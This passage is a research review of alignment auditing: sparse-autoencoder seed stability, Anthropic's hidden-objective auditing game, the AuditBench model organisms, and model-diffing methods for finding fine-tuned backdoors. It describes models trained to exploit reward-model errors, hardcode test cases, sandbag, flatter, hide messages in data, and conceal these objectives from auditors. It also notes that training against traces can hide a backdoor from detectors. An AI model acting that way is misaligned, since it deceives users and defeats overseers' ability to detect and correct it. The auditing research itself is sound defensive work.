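The overlap between seeds depends on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more features or a larger k, and more overlap with longer training or an older design that penalises activity instead of fixing k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three seeds at each of three values of k on a small Pythia model. They found that 64% of features reappeared in both other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most features were almost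 never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, because Lim and colleagues matched decoder directions only and allowed several features to share a partner.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another run. The mean was about 0.75, but many features appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features only slightly worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features' labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

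However, the unstable features lay in a region of activation space that was largely the same from run to run, so they were not just noise. Two runs can span the same plane with different pairs of axes, so that no axis in one run matches an axis in the other. In such a case, the claim that the model represents certain information in that region may hold across seeds even if the claim that a particular feature represents it does not.

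Standard performance measures don't reveal this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction at 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of features met the same strict matching rule, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. *Position* (2025), which urges the field to prioritize consistent features, shows that better design choices make features more consistent. Its TopK autoencoders reached 0.80 on a measure of the average correlation between paired features.

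Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features are stable. A predictor using six simple statistics reached an AUROC of 0.87 at k = 64, compared with 0.61 for a feature's frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When trained on the small Pythia model, the predictor worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models, but its AUROC on GPT-2 was 0.41, worse than chance. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges raised this to 0.77.

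Training interpretability tools from the same seed can also make results look better than they are. Another group found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using autoencoders from a public collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this.

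Other tools give more consistent results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reran its search for a circuit with three seeds and different subsets of examples. The circuits shared between 86% and 100% of their connections on average. All three runs examined the same model, so this is evidence that the search is reliable, but it doesn't show whether another model has the circuit.

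Controls need repeating too, because a single random draw can be misleading. As a comparison for the heads it had singled out, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled an equal number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the first random set was an outlier. It moved the measured result from 4% to 36%, while eight further random sets gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%. The first set alone would have suggested that almost any heads matter. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the first set was typical.

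### Two audio models

A claim about one network is most likely to hold for another that differs only in its seed. A 2026 audit examined two audio anti-spoofing models that differ somewhat more, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, which classify speech as genuine or fake. AASIST has about 298,000 parameters, while SSL-AASIST has 318 million, almost all of them in a pretrained speech encoder that replaces AASIST's fixed sound filters. The two models share the design of their later layers and were trained on the same labelled speech.

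The auditor examined nine findings on both models. Three transferred, three reversed, one held only under some conditions, and two no longer made sense. One finding that transferred was that a model's confidence predicts its errors on familiar kinds of recordings. One that reversed was about the master node, a component that supplied 29% of the final layer's evidence in AASIST but under 7% in SSL-AASIST, where other components dominated. The question of which sound frequencies carry evidence of a fake made sense only for AASIST, because SSL-AASIST's internal dimensions don't correspond to frequencies.

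Differences between seeds in how the final layer split its evidence were tiny compared with the difference between the models. Testing more seeds of AASIST would therefore have confirmed the finding about the master node, even though it was false of SSL-AASIST. The comparison shows that findings can fail to transfer between closely related models, but with only two models, the result of three out of nine can't be used to estimate how often that happens in general.

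### Which claims need another seed

Results from a second model can't refute the claim that a particular head in layer 3 of one Pythia model attends to the previous token, but Trott's results across seeds contradict the broader claim that Pythia models of that size do this in layer 3. He argues that interpretability researchers mostly want to make claims about populations of models. Any claim that a named neuron, head or direction is how models of some type do something therefore needs testing on at least one more pretraining seed, and the researcher should say which of Trott's axes the claim is about. A direction also has to be fitted again in each separately pretrained model, because the coordinates of one model have no fixed meaning in another.

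Testing a finding on only one more seed gives little evidence about how often it recurs. If it recurs in both of two new seeds, its true rate of recurrence could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. If it recurs in all nine of nine new seeds, the lower bound rises to 72%. These counts exclude the seed in which the researcher first noticed the finding.

To claim that a named autoencoder feature is one of the units a model really uses, researchers need to train the autoencoder again with another seed, even if the claim is about a single model. Paulo and Belrose recommend a more modest reading, that the features are one useful way among several of dividing up the activations. On that reading, a feature found with only one seed is still a good detector if it reliably detects something on new text.

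A finding that holds for only one model can be useful when that model is the one deployed. If a company serves a single model to all its customers, a monitor that reads one direction in that model can protect them even if no other seed contains anything similar. The company would need to test the monitor on new prompts and retest it after every round of fine-tuning, but another pretraining run would not show whether the monitor works.

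Developers of methods for finding hidden behaviours mean to use them on models they have not yet seen. All 56 AuditBench models start from the same base, so they test such a method on only one pretraining seed. Few developers can test on many more seeds when the models are large. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but say its makers have not released the checkpoints.

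## From one blind audit to a benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench grew out of an experiment on a single model organism. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was. The teams were practising alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for objectives or behaviours that its ordinary replies do not reveal.

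### A model that exploits invented errors

Developers train many chatbots using a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of replies. A chatbot can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better replies. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.

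The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on synthetic documents (texts written by another AI model) that presented all 52 errors as facts about reward models. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors in its replies, holding out the other five. By default, the resulting model readily said that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it not to reveal the reason for its odd habits.

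Anthropic reports that the model, trained on 47 habits, also exploited the other five errors. The habits had nothing in common except that the documents described them all as ways to score highly, so the model had probably learned not just those habits but a general tendency to do whatever reward models were supposed to favour. The five errors were held out to test whether the organism has the intended objective, whereas a held-out organism tests whether an auditing method works.

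In this test, the model might have copied the five habits from its reading, since AuditBench later showed that documents about a behaviour can be enough to implant it. The researchers therefore also tested the model on new errors that they introduced only at test time.

### How three of the four teams succeeded

An information barrier kept the auditing teams from learning how the researchers had trained the model. Three of the four teams could search a representative sample of the training data. After the teams' open-ended investigation, the trainers gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to find the root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and identify the full set of behaviours.

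All three teams with data access succeeded, and the fourth team failed. The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They also forced its replies to begin with phrases from an imaginary private scratchpad, and looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active on various prompts. Such techniques led the successful teams to the very small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models.

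Data access probably made the difference, since it gave three teams the documents that contained the answer. But the result alone is weak evidence, because if one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that one small set of documents may not explain what is wrong with a real model.

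One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team used prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic's researchers then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search found the documents equally well, so finding them did not require the model's activations.

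The features did help where the search failed. A search for the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching these features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the model adding chocolate.

### What blinding can and cannot do

An auditor who already knows a model's objective can use that knowledge in many small ways without meaning to cheat. They can reword a prompt until the reply touches on reward models, pick the one feature out of thousands that fits, and stop looking as soon as they find it. The teams in the game had to make these choices on other grounds, so their success is evidence that auditors can find an objective of this kind without knowing it in advance.

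But all four teams examined the same organism, so the game had a sample of one model. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate of similar teams on this organism. More teams would narrow that interval but would not show how often auditors succeed on other organisms.

The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model. No team received a clean model, so the game could not show how often they would have reported a hidden objective that did not exist.

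Auditors can take a blind test only once, because they know what to look for after the trainers reveal the answer. Anthropic later studied auditing techniques on the same model, which is a good way to develop them but not a blind test. Sheshadri and colleagues note that other researchers later made the audit repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, although it may recall the answer if its training data included the published results.

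### The open replication

The original organism was a version of a proprietary model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, and released it with its training data. They used the same documents but a simpler second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

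The researchers again withheld five errors from the second stage, and the model exploited those errors more after DPO than before. Copying from the documents can't easily explain this increase, since training on them had ended before DPO began. A version trained only on high-scoring replies generalised less well to the withheld errors. Without the withheld errors as a test, the researchers might have released a model that had many habits but no common objective.

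Two auditing techniques gave different results on the two organisms. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and third-person sampling makes it continue a description of the assistant. On the original organism, user sampling revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and third-person sampling did so in 11.4%. On the replication, both techniques worked before the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, but almost never afterwards. The organisms behave in nearly the same way but have different base models and were trained differently. Anyone who tested third-person sampling on only one of them could easily have been misled about how well it works in general.

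In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the 20 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and found one that was active when the model exploited errors, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimal places to a number. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. The finding was not blind, because the researchers already knew the full list of errors when they spotted the pattern. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

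### The 56 AuditBench targets

AuditBench replaces the single organism with 56 models that cover 14 behaviours. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

The researchers implanted a behaviour with transcripts by fine-tuning the model on 6,000 conversations. Half were general chat, and half demonstrated the behaviour without describing it. They implanted it with documents by using 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These texts describe the behaviour at length.

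A confession is a reply in which a model states its hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. In their first release in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the transcript models initially confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on about 51%. To reduce these rates, they built an automated interrogator to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove them. They used two training methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the rates were about 1% for the transcript models and 2% for the document models.

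The KTO models also had an unplanned habit of sometimes following a reply with an invented answer from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's investigations and found this in 2,240 (20%), all but five of which involved KTO models. A bug had caused it by putting user messages among the replies the models were supposed to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

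The habit was a training trace, and a clean sibling trained on the same faulty data would have had it too.

### How the agent earns its score

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target over several turns and set the target's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. In most configurations it has one additional tool. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with the true behaviour and counts the audit as a success if any prediction describes it.

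The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. If these runs were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the results depend heavily on the behaviour. With no extra tool, the agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If the correlation between runs on the same behaviour were 0.5, the 896 runs would give about as much information as 28 independent runs, and the margin would be about 18 points. Comparisons between tools are more precise because the researchers tested every tool on the same targets.

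### Results by tool and by training

The most successful tools use only prompts and replies. Prefilling fixes the opening words of the target's reply. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the target continue raw text. Prefilling, text completion and user sampling have scaffolded versions, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent receives all the outputs.

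| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between training configurations. Document models with supervised training against confession were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. Transcript models with KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

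The five white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prompts that draw out confessions were among the strongest. On transcript models with supervised training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On KTO models of both kinds, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. These results are somewhat surprising because the training against confession targeted what the models wrote under interrogation, so tools that read activations might have had an advantage.

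Some of the successes probably depended on traces of the training data. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool matches the format in which these models learned their behaviours. Such traces probably also helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent used scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared its replies to different users. A clean sibling trained on ordinary replies to Anthropic users might write the same messages, so the evidence of favouritism would have to come from the agent's comparison of the replies.

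### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the tool's outputs and a description of the true behaviour, then judged whether each output would help an auditor find that behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often gave the agent little help, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

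Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the implanted behaviour. Steering towards honesty often made targets claim misalignment they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. On the easiest group of targets, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

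The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. One organism writes code that passes the visible tests of an impossible programming problem and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the behaviour can see the connection, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A standalone test with an informed judge can therefore overestimate a tool, just as an unblinded auditor can.

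### No clean target

In the published AuditBench evaluation, Sheshadri and colleagues use unmodified Llama as a baseline to measure how strongly the organisms show their behaviours, but they describe no run in which the agent audits this clean model. Such a run would be hard to interpret anyway, because they tell the agent that researchers have inserted a behaviour and instruct it to keep looking even after it thinks it has found the behaviour. They also encourage it to finish with close to the maximum number of predictions if the evidence supports that many.

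The success rate therefore estimates how often the agent names the right behaviour when there is one to find. An experiment without clean models can't measure the false-accusation rate, which is the share of clean models in which the agent reports a hidden behaviour. An agent that succeeds on 58% of the organisms might report a hidden behaviour in none of the clean models or in all of them.

The scoring rule does not penalise wrong predictions either. An agent that never contacted the target and submitted ten of the 14 published behaviours at random would include the right one about 71% of the time (10 in 14), which is better than the best tool in the table. It would also wrongly attribute ten behaviours to every clean model.

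Some evidence suggests that false accusations are a real problem. The scan that uncovered the KTO bug also flagged other unplanned behaviours in the agent's investigations. When the researchers resampled the models about 17,000 times, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of replies, so they may have been chance outputs. This does not give a rate of false accusations per audit, because the agent was investigating models that had an implanted behaviour.

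Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five organisms to misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the replies, and five controls to reply well every time to the same kinds of prompts. They tried ten techniques for drawing out admissions, including prefilling. The organisms admitted to the behaviour no more often than the controls, so an auditor could not have used an admission to tell them apart. The test was more leading than an AuditBench audit, because many of its questions named the behaviour. The controls are clean siblings but not perfectly matched, since the organisms had about twice as many training examples.

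To measure false accusations on AuditBench, the researchers would have to add siblings of this kind, stop telling the agent that a behaviour is present, and allow it to report that it found nothing.

### Seven of 13 organisms passed a screening

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 targets show their behaviours more strongly than unmodified Llama, which is a fairly weak test. Kane and colleagues applied a stricter one before using AuditBench organisms in their own experiments.

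Their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, trains a small random share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need fewer trainable weights to learn to show it openly than a model without it. To test this fairly, they needed organisms that definitely had their behaviours, so they screened 13 built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model for which the AuditBench researchers had made a second set of organisms. All 13 had learned their behaviours from transcripts and then undergone KTO.

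Kane and colleagues preregistered two criteria. An organism had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of responses to triggering prompts. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of unmodified Qwen3-14B also had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 organisms met both criteria.

| Behaviour | What the organism does | Passed screening |
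|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Withholds information when users might harm animals | Yes |
| Anti-AI regulation | Expresses scepticism about specific AI legislation | Yes |
| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Yes |
| Defend objects | Grows defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects | Yes |
| Emotional bond | Steers users towards becoming attached to it | Yes |
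| Hallucinates citations | Invents sources on AI safety | Yes |
| Hardcode test cases | Presents code written to fit the tests as a full solution | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data | No |
| Defer to users | Agrees with users who are wrong | No |
| Flattery | Always flatters the user | No |
| Reward wireheading | Writes reward functions with exploitable flaws | No |
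| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions | No |
| Self-promotion | Subtly promotes itself in summaries | No |
| Increasing pep | Becomes far more peppy as a conversation goes on | Not screened |

An organism that fails the screening may still have its behaviour. It could flatter users in most of its replies and fail because unmodified Qwen flatters them nearly as often. The figure applies to only one of the four training configurations and to the smaller base model, so it does not show that nearly half of the 56 Llama targets are weak. It does mean that a tool could miss several of the Qwen organisms without being at fault.

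Limited-parameter fine-tuning separated all seven of the remaining organisms from unmodified Qwen3-14B. Because Kane and colleagues fixed the criteria in advance, they could not have dropped an organism for giving an inconvenient result. However, the result applies only to organisms that show their behaviour clearly. Even for those, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. Qwen3-14B, the organisms' ancestor, had not gone through AuditBench's fine-tuning, so some of the difference may have come from the fine-tuning itself. Kane and colleagues say they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates.

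### How a public benchmark becomes a development set

TrojAI's organisers kept their test and holdout models on a server. AuditBench released all its models, the training data and the list of behaviours, so anyone can build on the work but can also tune a method to the 56 targets.

This can happen without any team deliberately tuning its method. Suppose 20 groups each develop a method that would find half of all hidden behaviours in the long run, and each group tests its method once on 56 independent organisms. By luck alone, the best of the 20 would score about 62% on average. If other groups then adopt that method because of its score, they have used the benchmark to select it, and its next score on the same organisms is no longer a held-out result. The bias would be larger if the independent units were the 14 behaviours rather than the 56 models, and smaller if the methods tended to succeed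 on the same organisms.

Researchers have reused the AuditBench organisms several times. They were still a proper held-out test for the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues built. *WaXup* (2026) then introduced a modified way of training such adapters, used the same training organisms as Shenoy and colleagues, and reported AuditBench scores throughout training. The next group can consult those curves when choosing how long to train, though publishing them doesn't mean that anyone has used them to decide when to stop. Others have used AuditBench organisms to test perplexity differencing, which looks for text that fine-tuning has made more likely.

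Training new organisms restores independence only if they differ from the old ones in relevant ways. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses its own organisms, trained with AuditBench's two-stage procedure and four of its document sets. These models come from new training runs, but anyone who has developed a method on AuditBench is already familiar with their behaviours and recipe. A stricter test would use new behaviours implanted in a different way, and its organisers would keep the organisms private until the developers had finalised their method.

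## Methods that read traces of fine-tuning

The AuditBench agent had to find a prompt that triggered the hidden behaviour or get the target to talk about it. Some methods instead compare an organism with a reference model on text unrelated to the behaviour, and infer from the differences what the fine-tuning was about. This is a kind of model diffing, which studies a model by comparing its activations, weights or outputs with those of another.

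### Averaging the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the activation difference lens. They took 10,000 samples of web text and ran the first five tokens of each through the organism and its ancestor. At the middle layer, they subtracted the ancestor's activation vector h from the organism's and averaged the result over all samples, separately for each position j:

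δ_j = average over samples of (h_j in the organism − h_j in the ancestor)

The subtraction removes what both models compute in the same way, and the averaging removes changes that depend on a text's subject. This leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning has introduced for almost every text the model processes.

To turn the shift into words, the researchers used Patchscope, a technique that makes the model produce a word for a vector. They gave the organism a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words in pairs, such as "man → man", and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the model's activation with a scaled copy of δ. Because the model tends to continue the repetition pattern, the next token is usually a word that fits the vector. The words in a prompt can also influence the output, so the researchers used three such prompts and kept only the tokens that ranked high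 for all three.

One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". The top tokens for an organism trained on risky financial advice included "stocks" and "investments". A second language model classified each of the top 20 tokens as relevant or irrelevant to the training. At the most informative of the five positions, it classified between 20% and 80% of them as relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism.

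The researchers also steered the organism with δ, at the largest scale that left the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, an organism with an implanted love of cats produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". Its training data contained only number sequences, so in this case the shift can't simply reflect the data's vocabulary.

### What an agent could guess from the shift

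Minder and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent the decoded tokens, along with one steered and one unsteered reply to each of 20 prompts. In some configurations, the agent could also send a few prompts of its own to both models. The agent then described the goal of the fine-tuning, and a grader that knew the true goal scored the description from 1 to 5.

They tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and the last was the cat lover. Most goals appeared in several models, so the 33 organisms covered only 12 goals.

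| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One organism in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably counts single runs, of which there were five per organism.)

The agents without activation differences had ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts, and they did very well on the guessing-game organisms, which openly reveal what they are doing. On the other organisms, the agents with activation differences did so much better that the vectors must have carried information that was hard to get by chatting.

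But a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a false-fact organism, the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking. For a bad-advice organism, it had to name the topic or notice that the advice was bad. The 91% therefore largely measures how often the agent named the topic of the training data, while the 30% is closer to measuring how often it named what the organism had learned. A clean sibling trained on sound baking instructions would probably produce much the same tokens, so an agent that reported "cake baking" would correctly describe the sibling's training without having found anything wrong with it.

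### Why the trace is there

Every document in the cake set is about cakes. A model that leans towards cakes all the time will therefore predict the set better, and nothing in the training penalises this habit on other text. Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was overfitting of this kind, and tested the idea by removing it. They replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the ancestor's, and left the rest alone:

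new h = P h_ancestor + (I − P) h_organism

Here P is the projection onto the direction of δ, and I is the identity matrix. After the replacement, all three models predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at this, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced other directions for comparison.

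They then diluted the training data by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of web text to the 40,000 documents. Even the smallest amount weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and documents, no agent's average grade was above 2.

Dilution also made the organisms believe the false facts less firmly. In the Llama model, the trace disappeared at the first step and the belief weakened too, so that result gives little evidence about whether one can weaken without the other. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the belief while the trace faded, which is better evidence that much of the trace was not needed for the behaviour. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

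Broad training leaves much weaker traces than narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning, and weaker but partly readable traces in vision-language models adapted to one domain. They also compared some false-fact organisms with the model from before chat tuning, so the difference included both chat tuning and the false-fact training. The agent did about as well as it had when the comparison was with the chat-tuned model, so the narrow training was still detectable within a much larger change.

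Narrow training does not always leave a readable trace, though. Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of shift in two sets of organisms, on a scale where 100% means an organism is indistinguishable from its ancestor. The cake-baking organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained on documents scored about 75–78%. Wang and colleagues' own organisms scored at least 98.9% without any dilution. These organisms show demographic bias in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They had learned only which answer to choose, and a quarter of their training examples showed the correct choice when the trigger was absent.

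Minder and colleagues recommend diluting the fine-tuning data with as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour, but this is a questionable default. The medical organisms had almost no trace to remove, and Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the ancestor's in all six comparisons. They advise against adding chat data without a specific reason.

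### Perplexity differencing

Abu Baker, Baroni and Wilhelm (2026) look for the trace in whole passages of text, without needing activations. They have the organism complete about 10,000 three-token openings, then rank the completions by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a reference model.

The usual measure of how likely a model finds a text is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

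perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens)

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is more likely under the model.

Suppose the organism that brings up submarines produces these three completions (the numbers are invented):

| Completion | Organism's perplexity | Reference's perplexity | Ratio |
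|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the weather | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| A paragraph that turns to submarines | 4.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| A garbled list of names | 40.0 | 44.0 | 1.1 |

Comparing the two models' perplexities, by ratio or difference, ranks the submarine text first. Ranking by the organism's perplexity alone would put the weather text first, because small talk is easy for both models to predict.

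The ranking matters because the behaviour may be rare in the completions. If 20 of the 10,000 mentioned submarines, someone who read 100 at random would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A good ranking would put those 20 near the top.

Abu Baker and colleagues tested the method on 76 model organisms, and its mean detection rate on AuditBench was 0.73. The auditing agent's best success rate was 58%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different procedures.

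The method did nearly as well with a reference model from another family as with a closely related one, so it is practical even when the ancestor is unavailable. This result also suggests that the reference mainly serves to discount text to which any competent model would assign high probability. If so, the ranking depends more on what is unusual about the organism's writing than on exactly what changed since the ancestor. Choosing between an ancestor and a sibling as the reference raises further problems.

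The method failed on organisms that sandbag and on organisms whose hidden behaviour concerned the user's gender, probably because these behaviours produce no characteristic text. A model that deliberately gets a chemistry question wrong writes an ordinary but false answer, which would not stand out in a collection of random completions.

### Diff Mining

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. In the recommended settings, both versions of the model process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 unrelated texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised the most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded.

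Unlike perplexity differencing, Diff Mining produces a list of single tokens and does not need the organism to generate text. A token can reach the top of the list even if its probability has risen only from one in a billion to one in a million. Both models must use the same tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on organisms trained with increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to twice as much as the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every amount, and an agent that used its token list guessed the training goal better. The mixtures on which Minder and colleagues' agents failed had therefore weakened the trace of fine-tuning but not removed it.

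They also ran Diff Mining on the open replication of the organism that exploits invented errors in reward models. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, all of which appear in the list of 52 errors. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI". The top tokens related to at least a third of the errors, even though the organism's makers had trained it to conceal them. When the reference texts were in Spanish or several languages, colour words appeared, which match an error about Spanish replies. That error was one of those withheld when the organism learned to exploit the others, so the method probably detected what the organism had read in the documents.

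The matching was not blind, however. The list of 52 errors covers recipes, chemistry, mathematics, poetry and half a dozen programming languages, so almost any technical word matches something on it, and even "math" and "population" were counted as matches. A clean sibling trained on similar documents without the errors would show how many matches to expect by chance.

Kocher and colleagues took a model organism that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, and sorted its boosted tokens into groups that tended to rise together. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, because the synthetic documents had headings in capitals. The third group is a trace of the training data's format and gives no information about either false belief.

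### Behaviours that leak outside their trigger

A model organism with a trigger is supposed to behave normally without it. Perplexity differencing and Diff Mining use text that was not chosen to contain the trigger, so they can succeed only if fine-tuning also changed the model's outputs when the trigger is absent.

Fine-tuning can leave a trace on unrelated text even when the trained behavior doesn't appear in the replies. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built an organism that mentions whales when the prompt contains a code string. It did so on 94% of prompts with the string and 0% without it. On unrelated text, Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first among about 72,500 tokens. A second organism mentions whales in conversations about classical music. It mentioned them on 2% of other prompts, and Diff Mining again ranked "whale" first.

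Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often the reaction appears when the trigger is absent. This check can give a perfect result while the trace remains easy to read, because it measures the text the organism generates, and the leak may consist only of small changes in the probabilities of words the organism does not generate.

A hidden behaviour does not always leave detectable traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training specifically against these traces can hide a backdoor from methods that read activations or outputs. An auditor who finds no trace therefore learns little if the model's maker wanted to conceal something.

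### The same methods on clean siblings

Comparing the organism with its ancestor can't show whether a method has detected the trained behaviour or only the subject of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each of their five backdoors, using the same prompts as for the organism, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. The controls are close to ideal clean siblings, since they differ from the organisms only in how they answer when the trigger is present. The researchers then ran every method on the controls as if they were suspected of having backdoors.

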